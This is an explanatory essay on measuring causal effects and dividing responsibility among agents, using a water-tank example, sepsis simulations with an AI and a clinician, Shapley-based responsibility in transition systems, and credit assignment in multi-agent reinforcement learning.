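Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, starts from the total effect of a change, which is the difference in the outcome when everything downstream is free to respond. With O = 1 for an overflow, changing A's action from "open" to "shut" has a total effect of 1 − 1 = 0. Pearl then defines two partial effects:

- **Natural direct effect:** A shuts its valve, but B does what it did in the episode. Both valves are shut, so the effect is 0 − 1 = −1.
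- **Natural indirect effect:** A's valve stays open, but B does what it would have done if A's valve had been shut. Both valves are open, so the effect is 1 − 1 = 0.

Someone could produce both situations by tampering with B's sensor on A's valve. If A's valve is shut but the sensor shows it open, B waits and the tank does not overflow. If A's valve is open but the sensor shows it shut, B opens its valve too. In a similar business example from Pearl, a firm needs to know a decision's direct effect if it wants to hide the decision from a competitor, and the indirect effect if it wants to bluff the competitor into believing it has made the decision.

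The two partial effects add up to −1, although the total effect is 0. This happens because one open valve is enough to flood the tank, so B's reaction affects whether the tank floods only while A's valve is shut. If we instead measure the water entering the tank, at 60 litres for each open valve, the direct effect is −60 litres, the indirect effect is +60 litres, and the total is 0. Partial effects add up in linear models like this one, but the model of flooding is not linear because the tank overflows only past a threshold.

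For models that are not linear, Pearl proves two formulas that use the reverse change, which here means starting with A's valve shut and opening it:

total effect = indirect effect − direct effect of the reverse change

total effect = direct effect − indirect effect of the reverse change

For the tank, the first formula gives 0 = 0 − 0 and the second gives 0 = −1 − (−1). Both are correct, but only the second shows that shutting A's valve would have prevented the overflow if B had not reacted.

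### When data can reveal a path-specific effect

A path-specific effect extends this idea to any set of arrows in a causal diagram. Each variable receives the changed values of its inputs along the chosen arrows and, along the other arrows, the values those inputs would have had without the change.

Data do not always determine such an effect. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) use the AIDS drug AZT to explain why. AZT can cause pneumonia and headaches, for which patients take antibiotics and painkillers respectively. In the model, everything except the headaches affects survival directly. Experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without AZT, but cannot show the corresponding effect for antibiotics.

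Antibiotics are hard to exclude because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through them. To exclude only the antibiotics, we have to imagine a patient who has the pneumonia that AZT would cause but takes the antibiotics that the same patient would have taken without AZT. That requires knowing how often patients would get pneumonia with AZT but not without it, and nobody can both give a patient AZT and withhold it. Headaches don't cause this problem because they affect survival only through painkillers.

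A variable in pneumonia's position is usually called a recanting witness. A chosen path leads from the action through this variable to the outcome, and an excluded path also leads from the variable to the outcome. Avin and colleagues show that, if all the noise terms are independent, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness.

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a model in which an action can affect the outcome along four paths, two of which pass through a recanting witness. Under standard assumptions, data determine the effects along the other two paths, but in general they cannot separate the effects along the two paths through the witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) studies a path that avoids the witness. Even for this path, researchers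 who have observed the witness must assume that certain variables are independent across counterfactual situations. The paper extends the analysis to unobserved witnesses.

Recanting witnesses are hard to avoid when agents act over time. The water level after A's action affects later levels directly, because the water is still in the tank, and indirectly, through what the other controllers do when they read the gauge.

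### The effect through a chosen group of agents

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) begins with a hospital patient with sepsis. An AI system recommends a treatment, and a clinician can override it. Suppose the patient dies and that, according to a model, the patient would probably have lived if the AI had recommended something else. The alternative need not have been a better treatment, because it might have helped only by prompting the clinician to override it.

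To measure how much of an effect passes through the clinician, or any other group of agents, they compare three scenarios:

1. In the alternative scenario, the agent takes a different action and everyone reacts.
2. In the actual scenario, everyone does what the record shows.
3. In the combined scenario, the agent takes its recorded action. From the next step on, the chosen agents do what they would have done in the alternative scenario, and all other agents repeat their recorded actions.

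The counterfactual agent-specific effect is the probability of the outcome in the combined scenario, given the record of the episode, minus 1 if the outcome occurred in that episode or 0 if it did not. Triantafyllou and colleagues also define a version that averages over everything that might happen instead of using the record of a particular episode.

In version 2 of the tank, B opens its valve in the alternative scenario, so both valves are open in the combined scenario. The tank still overflows, so the effect through B is 1 − 1 = 0. This equals Pearl's indirect effect because B acts only once.

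Path-specific effects can give odd results over several steps. For example, a clinician might ignore the AI's recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different treatment at the first step might make the patient critical, so that the clinician takes over at the second. A path-specific effect that excludes the treatment's direct influence on the patient also excludes the clinician's reason to take over, so it is always 0. If we include that influence, the effect can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides the AI. An agent-specific effect avoids both problems, but it needs all three scenarios, while an ordinary path-specific effect uses only two.

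### Assumptions and estimation

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the recanting witness condition to prove that data do not determine the averaged version of the effect if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. The version for a single episode has the same problem, so they add an assumption called noise monotonicity.

The investigator puts each variable's possible values in an order. Noise monotonicity means that raising the noise never produces a value lower in that order, whatever the circumstances. One can build a model that satisfies this by laying the probabilities end to end on a line in the chosen order, as in Oberst and Sontag's four-state example. Data on states and actions cannot refute the assumption, because such a model exists for every decision process and every choice of order.

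The order of a variable's values can change the answer if there are three or more values, but not if there are only two. With two values, the assumption always gives the highest probability, among those consistent with the data, that the harm would have occurred anyway. If an action led to harm in a single step, this is the most favorable assumption for whoever took the action.

The estimation method has four steps:

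1. Draw noise values that are consistent with the record.
2. Rerun the episode with the alternative action and note what the chosen agents do.
3. Rerun it with the recorded action, making the chosen agents repeat what they did in step 2 and the others repeat their recorded actions.
4. Repeat many times, find the fraction of runs with the outcome, and subtract 1 if it occurred in the episode or 0 if it did not.

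The estimate is unbiased if noise monotonicity holds for the orders the investigator chose and if the model has the right probabilities, including the agents' policies.

### Wrong orders, wrong policies and a simulated hospital

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested these conditions in a simulation where they knew the true model. Six agents move through a graph and try to end up two to a node. They share a basic policy but act at random between 5 and 30 percent of the time, depending on the agent. From 500 failed episodes, the researchers selected 854 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 75 percentage points.

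They first gave the estimator wrong values for how often each agent acts at random. When these values were off by at most 5 percentage points, the estimates remained fairly accurate, especially for small effects. This is a mild test, because the estimator still had the right basic policy.

They then gave it wrong orders for the agents' three possible moves. The errors could be large, but they were relatively small when the order was exactly reversed. Reversing the order flips the line of probabilities end to end but leaves every counterfactual probability the same, so the remaining error probably came from sampling.

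In the sepsis simulator, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician can override each recommendation, and the experimenters varied how much the clinician trusts the AI. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital earlier. When a patient died, the experimenters checked whether the patient would have survived that round, a weaker result than recovery.

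The experimenters generated 100 failed episodes for each level of trust and selected 9,197 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of survival by at least 80 percentage points. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40 percent of the AI's selected actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. The average effect through the clinician fell as trust rose and reached 0 when the clinician always followed the AI. The path-specific measure could be positive even then.

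These figures describe only actions with very large total effects, so they don't show how often ordinary recommendations work through the clinician. Triantafyllou and colleagues did not know the true noise in this simulator and had to choose the orders themselves. Five other randomly chosen sets of orders gave similar average trends, which justifies more confidence in the averages than in the estimated effect of one recommendation on one patient.

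### Dividing the whole effect

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide an action's total effect between the agents' later actions and the changing state of the environment. They follow the first of Pearl's two formulas:

total effect = effect through all agents − reverse state-specific effect

The effect through all agents includes the later actions of the agent whose action we change. To find the reverse state-specific effect, we start from the alternative scenario and restore the recorded action, keeping everyone's later actions as they are in that scenario. In version 2 of the tank, we start with A's valve shut and B's open, and then open A's. The tank overflows in both cases, so the formula gives 0 = 0 − 0. The ordinary state-specific effect, which changes A's action and keeps B's recorded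 one, is −1 but does not appear in the formula.

The main example is a sepsis patient whose treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of ventilation, treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. The agents' later actions account for about 0.374 of this (45.6 percent), and the patient's changing condition accounts for the other 0.446 (54.4 percent).

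Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using such figures to adjust blame. The clinician may have been able to foresee the treatment's effect on the patient but not the AI's later recommendations, perhaps because the AI was a new version. Excluding the part of the effect that passes through the AI would leave the clinician with 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision.

The formula doesn't quite measure what the clinician could foresee. It calculates the state's part on the assumption that everyone has already reacted to the alternative action, and the clinician could not predict those reactions. The tank example shows the same problem more clearly. If A did not know about B's backup rule, A should have expected that keeping its valve shut would prevent the overflow. The ordinary state-specific effect of −1 matches that expectation, whereas the formula assigns the state an effect of zero.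 Pearl's second formula may be the better starting point for judging foresight.

### Dividing the two parts further

The effects through individual agents need not add up to the effect through all of them. If a harm would have been prevented only if two agents had both reacted, the effect through each alone is 0. In an experiment with 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulator, the sum of the effects through the AI and through the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95 percent. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore divide the joint effect with the Shapley value, using the effect through each group of agents as that group's coalition value.

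They divide the state's part among the steps, giving each a score proportional to how much the variance of the estimated effect falls once we know the noise at that step. In the example above, the patient's state at step 13 gets nearly the whole score. Across 437 actions in the simulator, a few states usually had most of the score, however long the episode continued after the action. An investigator may therefore need to reconstruct only a few moments accurately. But a high score identifies where the uncertainty was, which need not be where the patient's condition changed decisively. If nothing in the episode is random, every state has a score of 0, even if one of them decided the outcome.

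In a second experiment, a language model served as the planner for a team, telling two actors which objects to collect on a grid and where to deliver them. Some squares carried random penalties, which were lower for an actor carrying an object of the matching color. In the episode, both actors collected pink objects, and the team earned 183.2 points. The experimenters then made the second actor disobey and take a green object. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, and in one simulated rerun the team earned 199.0 points.

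The Shapley value assigned the entire effect through agents to the second actor. The first actor didn't react to the change, so its share was 0. The planner's share was also 0, although it had issued a new instruction, because it could not affect the grid directly. The calculation fixes the actors' actions, so changing only the planner's instruction has no effect. An investigator should be careful with this result, since any agent that works only by giving orders will get a share of 0.

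The planner's influence does appear if we change its own action. When the experimenters made the planner tell the second actor to collect the green object, the total effect was the same as before, but all of it now passed through the second actor's response and none through the state.

### What effects add to a list of causes

The table gives the effects for four earlier examples. The outcome is the overflow or the victim's death, so −1 means the change would have prevented it.

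| Change | Total effect | Effect if all others repeat their recorded actions | Effect through the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: A keeps its valve shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2: A keeps its valve shut | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Either version: C halts the flow | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Watched bodyguard: antidote in the wine | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition counts both A's opening in version 2 and the bodyguard's choice as causes, because each has an effect of −1 when the other agent's action is held fixed. The two cases differ in the last column because the assassin, unlike B, could have prevented the harm alone. The assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had been in the wine. If he had poisoned the water while the antidote was in the water, the victim would have lived.

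The effects cannot replace the list of causes, because in version 1 A's opening is part of a joint cause but has no effect by any route. When there is an effect, its route can suggest what to repair. For example, if a bad recommendation did most of its harm through the clinician's response, changing how clinicians review recommendations may help more than retraining the AI.

This calculation requires knowing how the other agents would have reacted. Suppose that B always opens its valve when A does not, but the investigator believes it does so only 70 percent of the time. The estimated total effect of shutting A's valve is then 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 instead of 0. The effect through B is still 0, because A's open valve floods the tank whatever B does. The formula therefore attributes the whole −0.3 to the state of the tank, and the investigator cannot tell from the result that the assumption about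 B was wrong. If B is a program, the investigator can test its reaction by running it with A's valve shut. If B is a person, it would be safer to repeat the calculation with several plausible policies and report the range.

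## Dividing responsibility across time steps

In a long episode, hundreds of actions may have had some effect on the outcome. People who disagree about responsibility often have different moments in mind:

- The **first error** is the earliest action that broke a rule or was unreasonable given what the agent knew.
- The **last chance** is the latest decision at which an agent could still have prevented the harm.
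- The **point of no return** is the earliest state after which the harm was unavoidable.

"Unavoidable" can mean that nobody had an action left that would prevent the harm, or that nobody was going to take such an action, given the policies they were following. If nothing happens at random, the point of no return in the first sense comes immediately after the last opportunity to prevent the harm, but in the second sense it can come much earlier.

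These moments can involve different agents. Suppose A opens its valve without first checking the water level, which the procedures require. B then switches off the level alarm for a scheduled test. C's policy is to halt the flow only if the alarm sounds, so C lets the water run and the tank overflows. A made the first error. Given C's policy, the overflow became unavoidable when B switched off the alarm. But C had the last chance to prevent it, because C could have halted the flow without an alarm.

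An agent that had the last chance to prevent an outcome is not necessarily at fault for missing it. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) assigns credit to the steps of AI agents that use software tools. It counts a step as a missed correction only if something had already gone wrong, the agent could see the discrepancy, and the agent had a feasible and permitted response. C heard no alarm, so C's inaction would probably not count as a missed correction. The method uses the whole record to choose which steps to examine, but it judges each step only by what the agent could see at the time.

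Researchers who study the logs of language-model agents also have to choose which step to blame for a failure. *ReCast* (2026) looks for a single decisive step by replacing one action and keeping the earlier history fixed, while *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks assume one correct set of steps.

### Adding up the risk

An investigator can measure how much each step raised the risk instead of choosing one moment. The risk at any moment is the probability of an overflow given the agents' policies and everything that has happened so far. *Causation, Probability, and the Continuity Bind* uses the philosopher Ellery Eells's term "probability trajectory" for a probability that changes over time in this way.

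| | Risk of overflow afterwards | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | 0.2 | |
| A opens its valve | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B opens its valve | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C fails to halt the flow | 1 | 0.4 |

The steps add 0.8 in total, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting risk (0.2). The total always equals this difference, because the risk after one step is also the risk before the next. No agent in the episode is assigned responsibility for the starting risk, or for any change in risk that the weather causes between two actions.

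The method can work well when one agent tries to repair the damage. Suppose B fixes a faulty alarm instead of opening its valve, making C 90 percent likely to halt the flow. B's step lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.1. If C still does nothing, C's step adds 0.9 instead of 0.4. The higher figure seems fair, because C ignored a working alarm.

C's degree of responsibility depends on how reliable C usually is. A supervisor who halts the flow nine times in ten has a responsibility of 0.9 for failing to do so, while one who never halts it has none, because the failure was predictable.

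In version 2 of the tank, this problem can affect every agent at once. If B is certain to open its valve whenever A does not, and C never halts the flow, the risk is 1 before anyone acts. A's opening its valve, B's waiting and C's inaction therefore don't raise the risk, even though A's action caused the overflow under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The total to divide is 1 − 1 = 0, so no agent is assigned any responsibility for the overflow.

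An investigator could instead calculate the risk as if every later agent would do its duty. If C's duty was to halt the flow, the starting risk in version 2 is 0. A's opening still adds nothing, because C should have halted the flow, and C's failure to do so adds 1. This fills the gap, but only by assigning all the responsibility to the agent with the last chance to prevent the harm.

The order of the steps matters too. Suppose that in version 1 A and B each open their valves on half of all nights, independently of each other, and C never halts the flow. On a night when both open their valves, the first to do so raises the risk from 0.75 to 1 and the second adds nothing, although the two valves work in the same way. One could average over both orders, as the Shapley value does, but the result would no longer describe how the risk developed that night.

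### Whether people judge by changes in risk

Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that people credit an event according to how much it changes the probability of the outcome. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *When contributions make a difference*, tested this with an invented sport. The three athletes on a team competed one after another, each scoring from 0 to 10, and the team needed 15 points to qualify. Forty-one participants rated each athlete's responsibility on a ten-point scale.

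When all three athletes had the same score and the team had already lost before the third competed, participants blamed the third about 2 points less than the other two. When the result was still undecided at that point, the difference was only 0.11 points. This supports Spellman's model. However, participants also blamed the third athlete more for a low score than for a high one, even when the team had already lost. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that people also consider whether a contribution would have mattered if things had turned out somewhat differently.

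In a second experiment, where the athletes did not know one another's scores, participants no longer reduced the third athlete's blame or credit when the result was already certain. Blame and credit seem to depend on the risk as the agent could have known it. But if an investigator measures each step by what that agent knew, the steps need not add up to the total, because one agent's estimate of the risk after acting may differ from the next agent's estimate before acting.

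Gerstenberg and Lagnado also cite a case in which someone poisons a victim, who then dies in a car crash before the poison takes effect. The poison made death certain, so the crash added no risk, yet people choose the crash as the cause of death.

### Delayed effects

An early action may matter only because of something that happens much later. Suppose A should open a drain at noon but leaves it closed. The tank overflows only if the drain is closed and B runs a pump test that evening, which B does on one day in twenty. A's omission raises the risk from 0 to 0.05. B then runs the test, which raises the risk by 0.95, to 1, although B followed the procedures and may not have known about the drain.

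The 0.05 is a reasonable measure of what A should have expected, but it is much too low as a measure of A's part in causing the overflow, because A's omission passes the but-for test.

Philosophers have tried to handle such cases by tracking the outcome's probability after the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singular Causation and the Evolution of Probabilities in Time* describes Eells's proposal that an outcome happened *because of* an event if its probability was higher shortly after the event than shortly before, and stayed higher until the outcome occurred. If the probability was lower afterwards and only gradually rose, the outcome happened *despite* the event.

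This requires choosing when to measure the probability. In the encyclopedia's example, a golfer hits the ball badly, and it bounces off a tree into the hole. At the moment of contact, the bad angle makes success unlikely. A moment later the ball is heading for the tree, and success is more likely than before the shot. Eells's account therefore implies that the ball went in because of the bad shot. The encyclopedia questions whether these probabilities are the natural ones. An investigator with a coarse log might miss the moment when the probability changed.

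Igal Kvart's alternative is to look for an event D, between the action and the outcome, such that the action raises the probability of the outcome given that D occurred. For example, birth control pills might lower a woman's overall risk of thrombosis by preventing pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. But if we know that she did not become pregnant, taking the pills raises the probability of thrombosis.

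For the closed drain, D is the pump test. Given that B ran the test, the probability of an overflow is 1 with the drain closed and 0 with it open. A's omission is therefore a cause, unless another event that A did not cause cancels this difference. In version 1, B's later opening cancels the difference that A's opening made, so A is not a cause. The but-for test gives the same result.

Kvart's method also helps in version 2, where D is B's valve staying shut. If B is an almost certain backup, the tank overflows when A's valve is open and B's is shut, but not when both are shut. If B is a perfectly certain backup, however, the valves are never both shut, so the probability of an overflow given that both are shut is undefined. The investigator would then have to set B's valve to "shut" in a causal model, as the Halpern–Pearl definitions allow. Hindsight credit methods in machine learning also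 reassess actions in light of what followed, but their purpose is to improve an agent's future behavior.

### States as players

Software engineers often represent a system as a transition system, a set of states and the possible moves between them. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues (2024) treat each state as a player and divide responsibility for a failure using the Shapley value, the Banzhaf index or a similar rule. To find the value of a group of states, they let those states choose new moves while every other state that the system passed through repeats its recorded move. The value is 1 if the group can then avoid the failure and 0 if it cannot.

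No move is recorded for states that the system never reached. The *optimistic* version assumes that moves from these states are chosen to help avoid the failure, and the *pessimistic* version assumes that they are chosen to bring it about.

In their first example, switch 1 sends a train to either switch 2 or switch 3. Each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. Switch 1 sends the train to switch 2, which sends it onto the unfinished line. The Shapley shares are:

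| | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Optimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The pessimistic version assigns a share of the responsibility to switch 3, although the train never reached it, because switch 1 could have prevented the accident only with switch 3's help.

In the optimistic version, every state that could have avoided the failure by itself has an equal share of responsibility, and the others have none. This makes it useful for finding the last chance to avoid the failure. Baier and colleagues apply it to a lost game of peg solitaire, in which the player removes pegs by jumping over them and wins if one peg remains. The player made 12 moves and was left with two pegs. The last position with a positive share came just before the eighth move, so that move lost the game, although the player could still make four more.

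*Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) uses the term "winning region" for the states from which a player can still guarantee avoiding a failure. If that player controls every choice, the point of no return is the first state outside this region.

An early decision may get no responsibility even though it could have led to a better route. In a model of Dresden's main station, Baier and colleagues analyse a train that arrived at the wrong platform. One switch has a pessimistic share of 3/4, because it could have corrected the route by itself. Three others have 1/12 each, because they could have done so only together. Four other switches begin another route to the right platform but have no share, because that route also passes through the switch with 3/4, which could have corrected the train's route without them.

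The optimistic version gives a strange result for version 2 of the tank. Suppose A, B and C move in turn, with a separate state for each combination of valve positions. Each then has a 1/3 share of the responsibility. B has a share for *not* opening its valve. Opening it would have led to a state that never occurred, with both valves open, and the optimistic version assumes that C would have halted the flow there. Yet C did nothing when only one valve was open. The method treats C's decisions in these two states as separate players, so it doesn't use C's behavior in one to predict its behavior in the other.

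The pessimistic version gives 11/60 to A's state, 10/60 in total to B's two states and 39/60 in total to C's three relevant states. Treating each agent's states as a single player changes the shares only slightly, to 10/60, 10/60 and 40/60, the same as under the Shapley value earlier.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to failures that do not happen at any particular moment. For example, a system may be supposed to run a pump again and again, but enter a loop in which the pump never runs. If some state in the loop has a way out, each round offers another chance to avoid the failure, so there is no last chance. The method still works because it treats each state as one player, however often the system returns to it.

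### How splitting an action changes the shares

The choice of players can matter much more than it did in version 2. In version 1, C could have prevented the overflow alone, and A and B could have prevented it together. Suppose the log records C's inaction at three separate steps, and we treat each step as a player. The Shapley shares then depend on whether C could have prevented the overflow by halting the flow at any one of these steps or only by halting it at all three.

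| C's part in the model | A | B | C in total | A's part of the $60,000 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player with a whole policy | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | $10,000 |
| Three steps, any one enough | 1/20 | 1/20 | 9/10 | $3,000 |
| Three steps, all necessary | 3/10 | 3/10 | 2/5 | $18,000 |

In every row, C could have prevented the overflow alone, and A did the same thing. If any one step was enough to prevent it, splitting C's inaction into steps increases C's share of responsibility, because a group is more likely to include at least one of C's steps. If all three steps were necessary, splitting reduces C's share, because a group must then include all of C's steps.

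Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues found the same effect in the railway example. When they replaced switch 3 with five switches, the pessimistic share of switch 1 rose from about 0.17 to 0.36, because switch 1 now needed only one of the five alongside it. The share of switch 2 fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Grouping the five switches into one player restored the original shares. They suggest this grouping if, for instance, one controller operates all five.

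A version of Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1) grade, in which k is the smallest number of other players a player needs, is less sensitive to such changes. A's grade is 1/2 in every row of the table, because A always needs only B. The grades of C's steps still change, since each step gets 1 if any one is enough and 1/3 if all are necessary. Baier, Klatt and colleagues criticize such grades for ignoring all but the smallest group. The objection is fair, but counting all the groups also makes the Shapley value sensitive to splitting.

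Some research on temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows", has a similar problem. Baier, Klatt and colleagues describe one approach that looks for the smallest set of recorded facts that would have to change for the statement to be true. If the smallest set containing a fact has n members, that fact's degree of responsibility is 1/n. Suppose A's valve would have to be shut at ten recorded steps to prevent an overflow. The fact that the valve was open at any one of those steps then has a degree of 1/10. If the log had recorded the valve half as often, each such fact would have a degree of 1/5. Other approaches compare the failed run with the most similar successful one, or use a logic that represents the order of events.

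*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* cautions that its shares are for comparing players within one game and should not be compared across models. This is sensible advice for researchers, but someone who owes $18,000 under one model and $3,000 under another will compare them. Mu and Najib consider agents that weigh their own goals against penalties for responsibility. An operator facing such penalties would have a reason to prefer whichever log format lowered its share.

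Treating each agent's whole policy as one player is therefore safer for dividing a repair bill, but the result doesn't show which of the agent's decisions to correct. An investigator can first divide the bill among the agents and then divide each agent's share among its steps. Recording C more often would then affect only how C's $40,000 is divided among C's decisions.

The investigator still has to decide what counts as one agent. If the plant replaces supervisor C with three programs, any of which can halt the flow, A's share of the bill falls to $3,000 again. The investigator should probably count the three programs as one agent if one operator controls them all, and as separate agents if different companies run them.

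## Why credit in training differs from responsibility

People who train agents also have to divide an outcome among agents and steps. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and changes its policy to favor the actions that earned more. A team often receives a single reward for everything its members did, so whoever trains it has to work out which actions earned that reward, a task called credit assignment. Credit assignment uses much of the same mathematics as responsibility attribution, but it can give a score of zero to an agent that helped cause a disaster.

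### The older methods

One could simply give every agent the team's reward. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, explain why this works badly in large teams: so many other agents affect the reward that each agent can barely detect the effect of its own action. They recommend difference rewards, which subtract what the team would have earned if the agent had taken a fixed default action:

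D_i = G(z) − G(z with agent i's action set to its default)

Here z is what all the agents did and G is the team's reward. Agent i's actions can't change the second term, so any action that raises D_i also raises G. A variant subtracts the average reward over the agent's possible actions instead of the reward under a default action. In an experiment where up to 1,000 agents each decided whether to include one faulty device in a group, this variant did best, and agents that learned from the shared reward struggled.

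For version 1 of the tank, let G be −1 if the tank overflows and 0 otherwise. The defaults are to keep the valves shut and to halt the flow.

| | Team reward under the agent's default | Difference reward | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A opens | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B opens | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| C does nothing | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A's difference reward is 0 because B's valve stays open, and the but-for test misses A's contribution for the same reason. This matters less in training, because A practises over many episodes. Suppose B keeps its valve shut in one episode out of five and C never halts the flow. A's opening then earns −1 in those episodes and −0.2 on average, so A learns to keep its valve shut. But if B always opens its valve, A's opening earns 0 every time, and the same is true for B if A always opens. Neither then learns to keep its valve shut, although together they could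 prevent every overflow.

Difference rewards usually require a simulator and a sensible default action. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a method called COMA. It trains a "critic", a neural network that estimates the team's future reward Q from the state s and the joint action u. An agent's credit is

A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′) Q(s, u with agent i's action set to u′)

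The sum runs over the agent's possible actions u′, each weighted by the probability π_i that the agent's policy gives it. In simulated battles from the video game StarCraft, COMA did better on average than other methods of its type.

With an accurate critic, A and B again get 0 in version 1. C's credit depends on how often it usually halts the flow. If it does so nine times in ten, it gets −1 − (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × −1) = −0.9 for doing nothing. If it never does, it gets 0 for doing nothing, because it did no worse than usual. The risk-based measure also depends on what C usually does.

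Other methods give each agent its Shapley value, calculated as for blame shares, except that each coalition's value is a learned estimate of what that coalition can earn. SQDDPG (2020) brought this approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that learning so many coalition values makes training unstable, and proposes learning the Shapley value from its axioms instead.

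### Credit over time

When the reward comes only at the end, the training method also has to divide it among the steps. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes a method that gives step t the credit

c_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

where p_t is a small network's estimate of progress after that step. A related method uses the change in the logarithm of the probability of success. Both resemble adding up the risk of an overflow step by step, with success in place of harm.

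Hindsight methods assign credit after the episode ends. In one 2026 method, a language model reads the complete record and writes alternative continuations for each turn. Zhang warns that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from contribution. It may not even be possible to tell from a text log whether an action helped. Suppose a hidden condition is present half the time, the agent acts only when it is present, and the task always succeeds. The log would look the same whether acting made success more likely or less likely.

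### Training teams of language models

GRPO, a common method for training language models, runs the same task several times, compares each run's reward with the group's average, and gives every word of a run the same credit. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, the agents took about 64 turns per task, so dozens of good decisions would get the same penalty as one bad decision on the third turn. The survey found 56 core methods for credit assignment up to July 2026, but only four were designed mainly for teams.

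*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapts the difference reward to a team in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus what the Solver earns alone, so a redundant Thinker gets 0. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on one set of mathematics problems by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main comparison. On another set, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 45 percent.

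*Who Deserves the Reward?* presents its method as Shapley-based, but for each worker it computes only the team's reward minus the reward with that worker removed. In version 1 of the tank, A would get 0 instead of the 1/6 that the Shapley value assigns. The planner, which acts only by giving orders, gets credit equal to a scaled average of its workers' positive credits. This part of its credit can't be negative, even if its orders did harm. The planner also shares in the team's reward, so failure can still lower its total credit. The trained team averaged 32.6 across four benchmarks, compared with 30.8 for the best rival.

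Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to removing agents, because this measures the value of an agent's presence and not of its message. They return to the moment before a message, sample several alternatives, let the rest of the team finish the task after each one, and compare the results:

credit of message j = average reward after j − average reward after the other messages

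With four reruns per message, the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, and a trained critic's correlation with the reference was 0.29. A two-agent team trained this way scored 8.3 points higher on mathematics problems than one trained with the stronger of two rival methods.

Removing an agent at a point in the run shifts the credit of every message it could have sent there by the same amount, so it does not change which message looks best. But the shift differs between points, so it can distort the comparisons between agents that blame depends on.

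These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) finds few methods that assign credit to messages or to an orchestrator's decision whether to create another agent.

### Credit and responsibility compared

| | Credit in training | Responsibility for a past event |
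|---|---|---|
| Purpose | to improve future behavior | to judge what the agents did |
| Scope | an average over many episodes | one episode with its actual noise |
| Baseline | mostly a matter of convenience | can decide who is to blame |
| Knowledge and intention | the critic may know more than the agent; intention plays no part | what the agent knew and intended can matter |
| Duties | count only if the reward includes them | can decide who is to blame |
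| Cost of an error | slower learning or a worse policy | the wrong party pays or escapes |

Credit in training and responsibility differ most clearly in how much the choice of baseline matters. If C's baseline action is to halt the flow, its difference reward is −1 for doing nothing and 0 for halting. If the baseline is to do nothing, the rewards are 0 and 1. C learns to halt the flow in both cases, because halting earns 1 more than doing nothing. But if the reward is read as a verdict on the overflow, C is to blame under the first baseline and not under the second.

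Noise also separates credit from responsibility, because credit averages over it. In the earlier example of the valve that A could open quickly or slowly, the tank overflowed half the time either way. Opening it quickly therefore earns a credit of 0 whatever the drains are like, but whether it caused last night's overflow depends entirely on the drains. Chen and colleagues call their credit exact, by which they mean that it is an unbiased estimate of an average. Their reruns draw new random choices after the replaced message, so they do not show what would have happened in the original run if only the message had changed.

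A training method can also use information that would be unfair to use in judging an agent. COMA's critic may use the whole state while each agent sees only part of it, and Zhang describes a critic that is given the correct answer and the way the episode ends. If A opens its valve when a hidden gauge shows that the tank is full, such a critic will penalise A. This does little harm in training, because A can learn only from the average over situations that look the same to it. But if the penalty were treated as blame for one night, A would be blamed for something it could not have known.

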